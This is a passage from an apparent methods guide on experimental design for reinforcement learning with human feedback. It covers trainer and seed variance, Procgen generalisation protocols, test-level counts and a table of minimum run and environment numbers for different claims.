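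In FRESH's trial, Xiao and colleagues changed the feedback and the random start together. This is an efficient way to estimate an average, but it doesn't show how much of the spread came from each. The number of trainers is also unknown, and it affects how well the average generalises to new trainers. Suppose trainers and random starts each add a standard deviation of 20 points. If a different person gave the feedback for each of the five runs, the standard error of the average is √(800/5), or 12.6 points. If one person gave all of it, the true standard error is 21.9 points, but an estimate from the spread of the five scores would be only about 8.9, because all five share that person's strengths and weaknesses.

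Researchers can separate the two sources by recording each person's feedback and training several agents on it. Two or three agents per person are enough for a rough estimate if there are ten or more people. This works for labels on recorded play, but with live feedback, a later agent may do things the trainer never saw, so the replayed feedback no longer fits its behaviour.

### Policies on unseen levels

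A claim that the trained policy copes with unseen levels needs a different experimental design. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Procgen suite for this purpose. Each of its 16 games can generate practically unlimited levels. The standard protocol is to train on 500 levels, or 200 on the easy setting, and test on the full range.

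Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because that is roughly where agents begin to generalise. They varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that, in nearly every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as Atari games present them. These agents appeared competent on the first several levels, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

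The failures can be dangerous as well as frequent. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid without stepping in lava. After training on 1,000 layouts, an ordinary DQN still sometimes walked into the lava on new ones. Averaging nine networks reduced these accidents, but similar averaging didn't help much in CoinRun, a platform game in which the fatal jump comes several steps before the fall. Disagreement between the networks did help predict a fall one step before it happened, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask a person for help.

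Human trainers should see only the training levels. In ten minutes at 20 steps a second, a trainer sees 12,000 steps, or about 0.05% of the 25 million in Procgen's easy setting, so a feedback model has to supply feedback on the rest. Researchers should report training and test scores for agents with and without feedback. If feedback raises only the training score, it has helped the agent memorise levels.

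Having few test levels limits precision in the same way as having few environments. Reveron-Fonseca's 64 test maps varied so much in difficulty that, for the agent without memory, they alone left an uncertainty of ±7.4 points about success on new maps. Training more agents would not reduce this uncertainty, but using about 140 maps would reduce it to ±5. Test levels are easy to generate, so a thousand per game is a reasonable default.

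Five hundred levels of one game count as one environment. On the easy setting, a run takes about three hours on one graphics processor, so ten runs with feedback and ten without in each of the 16 games would take about 960 hours. Each of the 160 runs with feedback would also need a ten-minute session with a trainer, or about 27 hours in total.

### Minimum designs

The table lists runs per method, and "new trainers" means that a different person gives the feedback in each run that uses it. The numbers for claims about new environments are based on the assumption that gains vary by about 20 points between environments, between trainers and between runs. If a pilot finds more variation, the trial needs to be larger.

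| Claim | Environments | Runs and trainers |
|---|---|---|
| This trainer's feedback helps in this environment | 1 | 16 runs if the gain equals the standard deviation between runs, 63 if it is half as large |
| Feedback from people like these helps in this environment | 1 | The same formula with new trainers, whose differences add to the standard deviation |
| The method beats the learner without feedback on this suite | Every environment in the suite | 10 runs in each, with new trainers |
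| The method is the best of several similar ones on this suite | Every environment in the suite | At least 100 runs in each, and possibly thousands |
| One setting works across this suite | Every environment in the suite | 3 runs of each candidate setting everywhere, then at least 10 fresh runs of the chosen one |
| The method wins more often than it loses in new environments of this kind | 6 drawn at random with no losses, or 9 with one loss | About 10 runs in each, with new trainers |
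| The method wins in at least 90% of new environments of this kind | 29 drawn at random with no losses, or 46 with one loss | At least 10 runs in each, with new trainers |
| The average gain in new environments is known to within about 12 points | 20 drawn at random | 3 runs in each, with new trainers |
| The trained policy copes with unseen levels of this game | 1 game, with 500 training levels (200 on the easy setting) and about 1,000 separate test levels | As for a claim about one environment |
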